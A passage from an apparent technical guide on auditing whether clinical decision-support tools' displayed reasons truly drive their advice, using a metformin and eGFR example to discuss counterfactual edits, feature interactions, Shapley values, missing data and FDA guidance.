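At age 60, a creatinine of 2.9 gives an eGFR of 24, and a creatinine of 1.0 gives 86. No adult with a creatinine of 2.9 could have an eGFR of 86, since even an 18-year-old man would have an eGFR of 31. If the tool receives this impossible combination and still advises stopping metformin, the advice may be sound, because one of the two results must be wrong and a creatinine of 2.9 suggests severe kidney disease.

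A language model may also have learned to treat creatinine as a separate reason. The US Food and Drug Administration based its metformin guidance on creatinine until 2016, when it switched to eGFR. A model trained on text from both periods could have learned either rule or both.

The tester should use the same equation as the laboratory. Traiwanatham and colleagues applied five equations to 46,788 Thai patients with diabetes. Depending on the equation, between 0.6% and 3.7% of those taking metformin had an eGFR below 30. From the same blood sample, the equation developed for Thai patients would give the man in the example an eGFR of 34, which is above the limit.

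Turk calls this problem incomplete propagation. An edit changes one part of the record while other parts still imply the original fact, and a model may treat the edited entry as a data-entry error. For impossible scenarios, such as the incoherent surgery edits, Turk plans to give half credit when a model's rationale identifies the incoherence. Each edited record would still need a separate check for leftover traces of the original fact.

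A change in the advice can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a tester raises the eGFR to 86 but leaves the creatinine at 2.9, and the tool's advice changes from "stop metformin" to "repeat the kidney tests before deciding". A flip rate counts this as a change, so the tester may conclude that the low eGFR drove the original advice, although the tool might recommend repeat tests whenever the two results disagree.

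A mismatch control can separate these explanations. The tester leaves the creatinine at 2.9 and sets the eGFR to 7, which would normally go with a creatinine of about 8.1. The mismatch is about as large as before, a factor of nearly three, but an eGFR of 7 is still a reason to stop metformin. If the tool again recommends repeat tests, it is probably responding to the mismatch. If it recommends stopping metformin, the change in its recommendation at an eGFR of 86 was more likely a response to the eGFR value.

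Mo and colleagues used evidence that was absurd but internally consistent, so their results don't show how a model handles two laboratory values that cannot both be right.

### When either finding is enough

Deleting the eGFR avoids the contradiction, but the test can still miss its influence when other findings are redundant with it. Let v be 1 if a program advises stopping metformin and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives v for records that contain neither, one or both of the kidney results.

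| What the program requires | Neither | eGFR only | Creatinine only | Both | Effect of deleting eGFR | Effect of deleting creatinine | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low eGFR or high creatinine | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Low eGFR and high creatinine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Low eGFR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction measures how far the joint effect of two findings differs from the sum of their separate effects:

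interaction = v(both) − v(eGFR only) − v(creatinine only) + v(neither)

For the program that accepts either finding, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Adding either finding to an empty record raises the output by 1, and adding both also raises it by only 1. A tester who deleted one finding at a time from the full record would measure no effect either time, and might report that the program uses neither finding, although it uses both.

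If the eGFR, the creatinine, "CKD stage 4" and the nephrology referral are each enough to sustain the advice, the tester has to delete all four before the advice disappears. Starting from a record with none of them is quicker. Adding each entry alone to that record shows that it is sufficient, and every pair has an interaction of −1.

Bolla and colleagues' deletion score counts only whether each answer changes, which they present as an advantage. But the program that accepts either finding would score 0, even if its displayed reason cited both.

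### Overdetermination in theories of causation

Philosophers and lawyers have long dealt with the same problem, which is called overdetermination. The usual legal test is whether an event would have happened "but for" the supposed cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

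Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, address this by testing whether the outcome depends on a factor under a contingency, meaning a supposed change in the other circumstances. Without the arsonist's match, the forest would have burned only if lightning had struck, so the lightning counts as a cause. They limit which contingencies a tester may consider, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. For the metformin tool, a tester would set creatinine to 1.0, remove the other signs of kidney disease, and then compare the tool's recommendations at eGFRs of 24 and 86.

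Halpern later proposed a stricter definition, in which the tester may hold other circumstances at their actual values but not change them. The lightning and the match together are then the cause, and each alone is only part of it. He notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition. Other researchers define a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, according to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). Under any of these definitions, a low eGFR has a causal role in the program that accepts either finding, so "because eGFR is 24" is at worst an incomplete reason.

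In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. For example, a metformin program might use the eGFR if the record has one and the creatinine only if it doesn't. This man's record has an eGFR, so the creatinine plays no part in the advice. If the tester deletes the eGFR, the program uses the creatinine and gives the same advice, so this test can't distinguish it from a program that accepts either finding.

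The impossible patient's record, with an eGFR of 86 and a creatinine of 2.9, is the only test that distinguishes the two programs. Given this record, the program with the fallback no longer advises stopping metformin, while the program that accepts either finding still does. A tester who rejected every unrealistic record would miss this difference.

Many risk scores are more like elections, because they add up small contributions from a long list of findings. In a 17-to-2 vote, changing any one vote would not change the result, yet Halpern notes that all 17 winning votes are causes under the earlier definitions. For such a score, it is more informative to report how many findings the tester has to change before the recommendation changes.

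### Liao and colleagues' tests of combinations

Liao and colleagues applied the same interaction arithmetic to medical diagnosis. They used the 500 structured cases, which came from a dataset called DDXPlus, and 200 narrative case reports each from CupCase and MedCase. They tested every subset of eight findings from each DDXPlus case and of six findings from each narrative report.

The five models were Qwen2.5-7B, OpenBioLLM-8B, MedGemma-4B, BioMistral-7B and Llama3-Med42-8B. Each had to choose a diagnosis from a list. The interaction of a set of findings S combines v_d(T), the margin for diagnosis d over its closest competitor, across the subsets T:

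I_d(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v_d(T)

For two findings, this is the calculation from the metformin example, with margins instead of 0s and 1s. For three, it is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting all the individual and pairwise effects.

Most strong interactions made clinical sense. Findings that pointed to different diagnoses or cancelled each other out accounted for 47.1% of the total strength on DDXPlus, 45.8% on CupCase and 52.2% on MedCase. Much of the rest came from findings that reasonably supported the diagnosis. Redundancy between supporting findings accounted for only 4.4% on DDXPlus, but it is probably more common in hospital records. Liao and colleagues chose the eight findings to play different roles and kept the other facts of each case in every prompt. If one of those facts duplicated a selected finding, that finding could appear to have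 no effect in any subset.

#### The clinical review

Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model produced each one. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable, and 11 invalid or shortcut-like. All five gave the same initial judgement on 77% of the items.

The software flagged 20 interactions because an absent or negated finding seemed to support a diagnosis, and all 11 invalid interactions were among them. In one, "no recent travel" supported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, information about rashes or peeling skin supported an inguinal hernia. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often the models misuse evidence.

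They then checked how many of the 11 they would have found with smaller combinations.

| Largest combination tested | Subsets scored per case | Share of interaction strength | Invalid interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single findings | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Pairs | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Triples | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The triple-level analysis necessarily found all 11, because they came from its own output. The table does show that four were pairs, seven were triples and none was a single finding.

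That split is also close to what chance would produce. Single findings made up 14.3% of the strong interactions on DDXPlus, pairs 26.2% and triples 59.5%, so a random 11 would include about 1.6 single findings, 2.9 pairs and 6.5 triples. Triples are the most common largely because eight findings form 56 triples but only 28 pairs. Single findings had the strongest average effect, at 2.98, compared with 2.48 for pairs and 2.16 for triples. The study gives good reason to test combinations, but the 0 of 11 doesn't measure how often single deletions miss a problem.

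#### What a positive interaction means

A positive interaction doesn't always mean that the findings support the diagnosis. Suppose a model initially rates asthma, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung as equally likely. Fever raises the log-probability of pneumonia by 2, and leg swelling raises that of a clot by 2. Either finding alone lowers the margin for asthma from 0 to −2. With both, the margin is still −2, because it compares asthma only with its closest competitor. The interaction is −2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +2, although neither finding favours asthma. "No recent travel" could be part of a positive interaction for asthma in the same way.

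Liao and colleagues used targeted edits to test whether suspicious findings affected the diagnosis as a whole. In their main examples, removing the skin findings raised the margin for inguinal hernia by 2.25 and for influenza by 3.75, so those findings had supported the competing diagnoses. Removing them lowered the margin for lupus, which can affect the skin, by 7.50.

A larger check used 86 DDXPlus records. Editing the skin findings had a strong effect in 29.3% of hernia cases with strong skin interactions, 27.8% of a comparison group with weak skin interactions, and 45.0% of cases where skin findings were clinically relevant. The comparison group had only five records, but the result gives little sign that a strong interaction predicts how much editing a finding will change the diagnosis.

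The researchers also re-tested 300 suspicious interactions with different prompts, a different order of options, and "not specified" in place of deleted findings. Of these, 120 still looked suspicious after every check, and the share that reviewers confirmed as invalid rose from 55% to 80%. But by those percentages, the checks discarded about 69 of the 165 confirmed problems. An auditor who wants a short list of likely faults would accept that loss, but one trying to find every fault might not.

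The models replied with only an option letter, so the study doesn't test displayed reasons. An auditor could adapt it by testing the findings that a tool cites, one at a time and in pairs. For eight findings, the auditor would need 37 versions of each record. If the tool didn't provide probabilities and the auditor ran each version 20 times, the test would take 740 runs per patient.

### Keeping the edited record consistent

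Testing pairs reveals redundancy, but many of the edited records may still be unrealistic. There are several ways to produce more realistic ones.

| Remedy | Applied to the metformin patient | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edit related fields together | Set creatinine to 1.0 and eGFR to 86, and remove signs of kidney disease from the problem list, referrals and letters | A clinician has to find every trace |
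| Propagate the change through a causal graph | Set creatinine to 1.0 and let the graph update the eGFR and later entries | Someone has to specify the graph, and any mistake in it affects the record |
| Match real patients | Compare him with a similar metformin user whose eGFR is near 86 | The patients also differ in other ways |
| Generate whole cases | Have a language model write complete records from two lists of values | The wording changes throughout, and the text is artificial |

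Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, combined a causal graph with whole-case generation. One of their three datasets consists of artificial medical forum posts, and a model has to identify each poster's disease. The researchers specified equations that determine each symptom from its causes and random noise. To create a counterfactual, they kept the noise fixed, changed one symptom and recalculated everything downstream of it. GPT-4o then rewrote the post from the new values, using the same author profile and narrative outline.

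In a causal graph, changes pass only from causes to effects. Kidney function affects creatinine, and the laboratory calculates eGFR from creatinine. If the tester set the eGFR to 86, creatinine would stay at 2.9, and the result would be the same impossible patient. The tester has to change creatinine or kidney function instead.

Toker and colleagues used their counterfactuals to score other ways of estimating a concept's effect. On the disease posts, the best matching method looked for a similar post that already had the desired value of the concept. Its average error was 0.36, compared with 0.67 when a language model edited the original post. It also ranked the effects of two changes correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 36% for the edited posts.

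An earlier benchmark, based on restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand, gave the opposite result. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because their edits resemble human ones. The ranking of the remedies therefore depends on what counts as a correct counterfactual. Matching also had an advantage in the newer test, because the candidate matches came from the same generator as the test posts. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs aren't meant to mirror the real world.

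*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a different approach, which learns a graph of the concepts the language model appears to detect. The graph could show that a tool treats a nephrology referral as evidence of kidney disease, whatever the referral was for. The method needs examples covering many combinations of concepts, so it generates chains of counterfactuals to supply them.

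Matching real patients ensures that every record is possible, but suitable matches may be scarce. To test whether the referral matters, the tester would need patients who take metformin and have an eGFR near 24 but no referral. Among 30,805 metformin users at two Thai hospitals, Traiwanatham and colleagues found only 340 with an eGFR below 30 by the 2021 equation. Most of those 340 may also have had a referral.

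### Finding out which field mattered

Editing only the eGFR produces a record of an impossible patient. If the tester instead edits all the kidney findings together and the recommendation disappears, something about kidney function drove it, but the test can't identify which field was responsible. Better editing software can't remove this dilemma, because measuring the effect of eGFR while holding creatinine fixed requires a record in which the two disagree.

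Deleting the other kidney findings from both copies partly solves the problem. The tester can compare an eGFR of 24 with one of 86 in records that have no creatinine, kidney diagnosis or referral, then compare a creatinine of 2.9 with one of 1.0 in records that have no eGFR, kidney diagnosis or referral. All four records could belong to real patients. If the advice changes in both comparisons, either result can change it alone. This doesn't show which result drove the advice for the original patient, because the program that uses creatinine only as a fallback would also change its advice in both comparisons.

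How much this matters depends on the reason the tool displays. If the reason is "Because kidney function is poor," which names no particular field, editing all the kidney findings together is a fair test. Testing "Because eGFR is 24" also requires changing eGFR alone, even when some of those edits are unrealistic. A vendor whose tool passes only the joint test could display the broader reason.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

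SHAP scores face the same dilemma because the software has to fill in some of the patient's features, and there are two common ways to do so. Interventional Shapley values, the kind described earlier, take the missing features from background patients, whatever the known features are. Conditional Shapley values use only what is likely given the known features:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

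conditional: v(S) = average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

Here f is the model, x_S contains this patient's values for the features in S, and X_rest contains the background values for the other features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the two methods agree when features are uncorrelated.

Suppose a tenth of the background patients have both a low eGFR and a high creatinine, and the rest have neither. Four programs output 1 for "stop metformin" and 0 otherwise. For the man in the example, the scores are:

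| What the program requires | Interventional: eGFR | Interventional: creatinine | Conditional: eGFR | Conditional: creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High creatinine | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Low eGFR | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Either | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The conditional scores are the same for all four programs. One program reads only creatinine, but a low eGFR means that the creatinine must be high, so knowing that the eGFR is low raises the expected output from 0.10 to 1. The eGFR therefore gets half the credit, although the program never reads it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a model ignores one of two correlated features but the conditional method can still credit it.

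If a program uses only one field, interventional scores identify it, but they can't distinguish the program that accepts either finding from the one that requires both. The interactions calculated earlier do distinguish them, because the interaction is −1 for the first program and +1 for the second.

Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses redlining, where a lender never uses race directly but relies on a proxy for it. A conditional score can reveal that information about race is reaching the decision. But such a score would be a poor basis for displaying "because eGFR is 24", since a clinician will take that to mean the tool used the eGFR.

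*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes interventional values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. In its lending example, interventional values were the better guide to changing the model's prediction. In a biological example, which aimed to discover which features truly mattered, conditional values did better with a model trained to use few features. Such a model may keep one of two correlated features and drop the other, whereas other training methods spread the weight across both. How developers train a metformin tool may therefore affect whether it relies on eGFR, creatinine or both, even if its advice is almost always the same.

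However, interventional values rely on impossible patients. In the example, nine in ten records that combine this man's eGFR with background values would have a healthy creatinine. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the dispute over which values to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional values confuse association with causation, and recommended interventional values for nearly every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that interventional values test a model on combinations that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

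Some researchers have looked for a compromise between interventional and conditional values. One method calculates interventional values using only realistic combinations of feature values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates a feature's direct effect from the part due to its dependence on other features. If a tool displays ordinary SHAP scores, the hospital should ask the vendor whether they are interventional or conditional. A high conditional score for eGFR is no evidence that the tool uses eGFR.

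## Missing findings

When a finding is deleted from a patient's record, a clinical decision-support system may fill in a number, apply a default rule, or treat the gap as information about the patient. The same deletion can therefore give opposite results in two systems that use the finding in the same way.

### Four states of a finding

| State | Example | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Measured and abnormal | eGFR 24 | Kidney function was poor on that date |
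| Measured and normal | eGFR 86 | Kidney function was adequate on that date |
| Explicitly absent | "No chest pain" | Somebody checked, and the patient did not have it |
| Not recorded | No mention of chest pain | The patient may or may not have had it |

Replacing "CKD stage 4" with "no known kidney disease" is a contradiction test, while erasing the entry is a deletion test. An empty tick box beside "kidney disease" may mean that a doctor ruled it out or that nobody asked. If the software stores both as 0, the tester can't run the two tests separately on that field. Language models can also mishandle statements that something is absent, as Liao and colleagues found with "no recent travel".

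A laboratory result may be missing because someone lost it or because nobody ordered the test. When nobody ran the test, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) call the recorded value "structurally undefined" in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*. The patient's blood still contained some amount of the substance, but there is no result to recover. Software often stores a code in place of the result. In their example, two patients have lactate results of 4.2 and 1.1 mmol/L, and two untested patients both get −1.

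Such codes can cause errors. Suppose the metformin tool stores a missing eGFR as −1 and advises stopping the drug whenever the stored value is below 30. Deleting a low eGFR would leave the advice unchanged. The tool could also display "because eGFR is low" for a patient whose kidney function has not been tested.

### What deleting the eGFR can trigger

The four tools below all advise stopping metformin when the record has an eGFR below 30. They differ only in what they do when the eGFR is missing. The man's creatinine stays at 2.9 throughout.

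| Without an eGFR, the tool | Delete the eGFR | Change the eGFR to 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the average for metformin users, about 80 | Advice disappears | Advice disappears |
| Calculates the eGFR from the creatinine | Advice stays | Advice disappears |
| Advises stopping by default | Advice stays | Advice disappears |
| Asks for a kidney test | Request replaces advice | Advice disappears |

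The contradiction test gives the same result for all four tools, which is correct because they all use a recorded eGFR in the same way. The deletion test mostly shows how each tool handles a missing value.

If the tool fills in an average, the deletion becomes a contradiction test with a value that the tester did not choose. In a kidney clinic where the average eGFR was 28, the same deletion would leave the advice unchanged. If the tool calculates the eGFR from creatinine, it restores the deleted number. If it uses a default rule, the advice stays but the reason should change, perhaps to "because there is no recent kidney result". If the tool still displays "because eGFR is 24", that reason is false.

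When an eGFR value is deleted, requesting a kidney test is often the safest response. But the tool might make the same request whether the deleted value was 24 or 86, so the request gives little information about the original value. A deletion score that counts any change in the output would still treat the request as evidence that the displayed reason drove the recommendation.

The same preprocessing can interfere with contradiction tests. If a tool recalculates every eGFR from creatinine, it will replace the tester's 86 with 24 before the model receives it. If it rejects results that conflict with each other, it may treat the 86 as missing. The tester should therefore ask the vendor for a log of the values that reached the model.

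### Informative missingness

Clinicians order tests for a reason, so whether a patient has a test result can help predict the patient's outcome, whatever the result is. Researchers call this informative missingness. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) describes such selective measurement as the rule in routinely collected health data. In a cohort of 707 patients, *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) found that everyone had blood pressure readings, but 57% had no HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and more than 99% had no creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function.

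An early large demonstration came from Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*. They studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked whether the records listed each patient as alive three years later. Their first experiment predicted survival from age, sex, race and whether the patient was given a particular test. Whether a patient had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of 272 tests. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests common in routine check-ups.

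The second experiment compared the test result with the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test). The result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%), including creatinine. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm.

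Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time. Timing might add less to a model that also included the patients' diagnoses and drugs. Some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test does not reflect only the doctor's concern. The study shows that ordering patterns contain information software could use, but not whether a particular tool uses it.

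### Models that rely on clinicians' decisions

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. Their fullest model used demographic data, information available at admission, and charges from the first day in hospital. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to published models that used the full record. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model had no laboratory results, but the charges indicated what clinicians had decided to do.

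A tool that depends on such decisions may fail before clinicians have made them. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The AUROC fell to 0.47 when predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment were also excluded.

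The updated version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Yang, Jiao and colleagues report that the range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the model's inputs include medication, procedures and nursing assessments.

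These comparisons can't measure how much either model relied on clinicians' decisions. Stopping the evaluation earlier changes which patients and predictions it includes, and a doctor may suspect sepsis well before ordering anything. To find out whether an order affected a particular patient's score, someone has to change that order in the model's input and run the model again.

It can be acceptable for a model to use clinicians' decisions. CONCERN, an early warning system that Shahin and colleagues discuss, predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' documentation. If it displayed "because nurses are charting more often", the reason could be faithful and useful. If it instead displayed the temperature the nurses had charted as its reason, it would mislead clinicians.

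### The value-and-presence test

Hospital data alone cannot always separate the information in a test's result from the information in the decision to order it. Shahin and colleagues prove this for a single dataset in which the decision may depend on the level of the substance being tested. Nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been, and different assumptions about them fit the data equally well. In one small example, the result and the decision to order the test together provide either 0.247 or 0.556 bits of information about the outcome, depending on the assumption.

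An auditor testing software can avoid this limit by choosing the inputs. Some models receive two inputs for each lab test, the result and a flag, called a missing indicator, that shows whether anyone measured it. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of infections from central lines, considered such flags because gaps in the data may contain information about the patient. A display that groups both inputs under "eGFR" could show "because eGFR is 24" when the flag had most of the influence.

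Suppose the metformin tool works this way and advises stopping the drug when its score is at least 0.50. The auditor sets the number and the flag separately, changes nothing else, and records the score.

| Number in the eGFR field | Flag set to "measured" | Flag set to "not measured" |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 86 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Deleting a result can make a tool seem to rely on the result's value when it is responding mainly to the fact that someone ran the test. If the software replaces a missing eGFR with 86, deleting the man's result changes both the number and the flag that records whether his kidneys were tested. The score falls from 0.85 to 0.20, which looks like strong support for "because eGFR is 24". The contradiction test changes only the number, and the score falls only to 0.75, which leaves the advice unchanged. The number therefore accounts for 0.10 of the drop after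 deletion, and the flag accounts for the other 0.55.

According to the table, adding a normal eGFR of 86 to a record with no kidney result also raises the score from 0.20 to 0.75. The tool would then advise stopping metformin, even though a normal result is no reason to stop it.

A hospital without access to the flag can run a rougher version of the test using four records. The first contains an eGFR of 24 and the second an eGFR of 86. The third contains "kidney function tests ordered, results pending", and the fourth has neither an order nor a result. The difference in output between the first two records shows the effect of the value, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the order. All four records should omit creatinine and other signs of kidney disease.

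Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that patients with kidney failure are more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine tests between 10 pm and 6 am. If a tester changes the man's result but leaves a 3 am time stamp, a possible sign of kidney failure remains in the record. A separate comparison of the same result with 3 am and 3 pm time stamps would show whether the tool uses the time.

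### Editing before or after imputation

Imputation, or filling in a missing value, usually happens after data leave the record and before they reach the model. Suppose nobody has tested the man's kidneys, but his problem list still includes "CKD stage 4". The software imputes an eGFR of 27, and the tool displays "Stop metformin because eGFR is 27."

| Edit | Before imputation | After imputation |
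|---|---|---|
| Erase "CKD stage 4" | Imputed eGFR rises to 70, and the advice disappears | eGFR stays at 27, and so does the advice |
| Set the eGFR to 86 | Both the number and the missing indicator change | Only the number changes |

Both results for "CKD stage 4" are correct. The diagnosis affects the advice through the imputed eGFR, and an edit made after imputation doesn't change that number. An auditor has to know which test the vendor ran, because editing before imputation tests the whole system the clinician uses, while editing afterwards tests only the model. In this example, the displayed reason is faithful to the model but misleading to a clinician, who will assume that a laboratory measured the eGFR of 27. "Because we estimate a low eGFR from the recorded kidney disease" would describe the system better.

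Imputed values can also reveal that a result is missing, even without a separate flag. If the laboratory reports eGFR in whole numbers but the software fills every gap with an average of 79.6, a model can learn that 79.6 means "not measured". Shahin and colleagues show that filled-in values carry no information about whether a test was ordered only if they follow the same distribution as the measured ones. To check for this problem, the auditor can change 79.6 to 80 after imputation. A large change in the score would suggest that the model is using 79.6 as a code.

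Some imputation methods fill in a missing value partly at random, so the same record may get different values on different runs. The auditor should save the imputed value from each run, or hold it constant, before attributing a change in the advice to an edit.

The vendor may also have tested the system with a different method of handling missing data from the one the hospital uses. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) notes that validation studies often handle missing data differently from the development work, and that the deployed system may differ from both. A system that passed a deletion test when the missing value was estimated from creatinine could fail at a hospital whose software fills in an average.

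### Language models and absent data

A language model needs no imputation step, because the software can leave a missing test out of the prompt. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, studied how different ways of presenting missing tests affected models' predictions of death in hospital for 500 coronary-care patients. The models saw laboratory results from the first 48 hours. The researchers either left out the missing tests or listed them as "Not measured". They also tried asking the models to work out what the gaps might mean, and giving them possible explanations, for example that doctors may omit a test because a patient is stable.

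The table gives the log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.69.

| Model | Left out | "Not measured" | Asked to infer the meaning | Told the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |

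Writing "Not measured" made little difference on average, but it changed the predictions for individual patients, improving some and worsening others. Explaining what a missing test meant helped every model. Part of the improvement may have come from lower risk estimates for all patients, since an instruction that links missing tests to stability could correct a general tendency to overestimate risk.

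In an audit, the effect of deleting a finding can therefore depend on the vendor's hidden instructions. If the metformin tool's prompt says that doctors omit kidney tests in healthy patients, deleting the eGFR gives the tool evidence that the patient is healthy. The auditor should use the deployed prompt and the hospital software's wording for a missing result. Kobayashi and colleagues also point out that a patient may give a chatbot only part of a blood test. The omission then reflects what the patient chose to enter, not a doctor's decision.

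#### Answering without the necessary data

Language models often give an answer when they should request more information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Claude Opus 4.8 still gave a confident wrong answer to about a fifth of the edited questions. The six models in Turk's study adapted poorly when edits removed biomarker results.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compared a model's decisions about whether to answer with human judgements, using questions from which the researchers had removed important information. Annotators thought declining to answer was appropriate in 77.55% of cases. The model declined in only 13.16% of those cases, and 71.43% of its refusals were appropriate. These percentages could come from as few as 49 questions, 38 of which called for a refusal. The model would then have refused seven times, five of them appropriately. The exact rates are therefore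 uncertain, though failing to decline in 33 of 38 cases would still be a serious failure.

Telling a model to ask questions does not reliably solve the problem. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. A model also has to identify gaps that don't matter. If the record lacks an eGFR but gives the man's age, sex and creatinine, the tool has enough information to calculate it.

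*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a clinical judgement is still possible with incomplete information. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) objects that the benchmark creates its cases by progressively removing facts, so the cases with more facts tend to be the answerable ones. A model could do well by counting facts. An audit can separate the number of facts from answerability by deleting several irrelevant entries from one copy of the metformin record and all the kidney results from another. The model should request a test only for the second copy.

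#### Reasons that cite absent findings

The error rates above are for the system's answers. The reason it displays can also be wrong, independently of the answer, if it cites a finding that is not in the record. After each deletion, the auditor should check every finding in the new reason against the edited record.

| Reason displayed after the eGFR is deleted | Other kidney data in the record | Likely explanation |
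|---|---|---|
| "eGFR is 24" | Creatinine 2.9 | The tool calculated the eGFR |
| "eGFR is 24" | None visible | The tool has another copy, perhaps in a letter or an earlier session |
| "eGFR is 31" | None | The tool estimated or invented a value |
| "No history of kidney disease" | None | The tool treated an unrecorded finding as explicitly absent |

The auditor can then calculate the share of displayed reasons that cite at least one finding with no source in the record. Calculated values should form a separate category because a clinician can check them. The last row is easy to miss because the sentence sounds like part of an ordinary medical history. A clinician could take it to mean that somebody had asked about kidney disease.

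An invented value may still affect the recommendation. If a language model writes "eGFR is 31" in its reasoning before it answers, the auditor can edit that sentence and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Causes outside the record

A fact that never reaches a model can still influence its advice indirectly, by affecting what else is in the record. Suppose a doctor thought the man looked unwell, wrote nothing about it, and referred him to nephrology. A tester can edit the referral but not the doctor's impression. If the advice changes, the tester can conclude that the referral influenced it, but not why the doctor made the referral. Deleting orders and referrals may not remove every sign of the doctor's concern, because suspicion can also prompt extra physiological measurements, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues note.

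This limits what a passed test can show at another hospital. If doctors there refer patients later or less often, the same referral will indicate a different level of concern. The software may treat it as before, so the edit test will give the same result even though the recommendation is less accurate.

A tool may also use inputs that don't appear on the screen the tester edits, such as the time of an order, the ward, the author of a note or data from an earlier visit. The vendor should supply a complete list of inputs, and the audit report should list which ones the tester changed and which stayed fixed.

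Even a complete list includes only what the hospital recorded. If the man stopped taking metformin last month and nobody updated his medication list, the tool could still recommend stopping the drug, even if it passed every test of its response to eGFR.

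## Auditing a system before deployment

A hospital that wants to know whether a tool's displayed reasons drive its recommendations will usually have to arrange the tests itself. US and EU rules extensively cover how software is explained to users, but none of the main ones requires a developer to show that a displayed reason drove the recommendation.

### What the rules require

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. The others limit the data it can analyse and the kind of advice it can give.

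FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. To meet the condition on independent review, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling should:

- state its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- name the inputs it needs and explain how to obtain them
- describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm
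- show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted inputs

FDA adds that clinicians should be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. The guidance is not binding, and a developer can meet the condition in another way.

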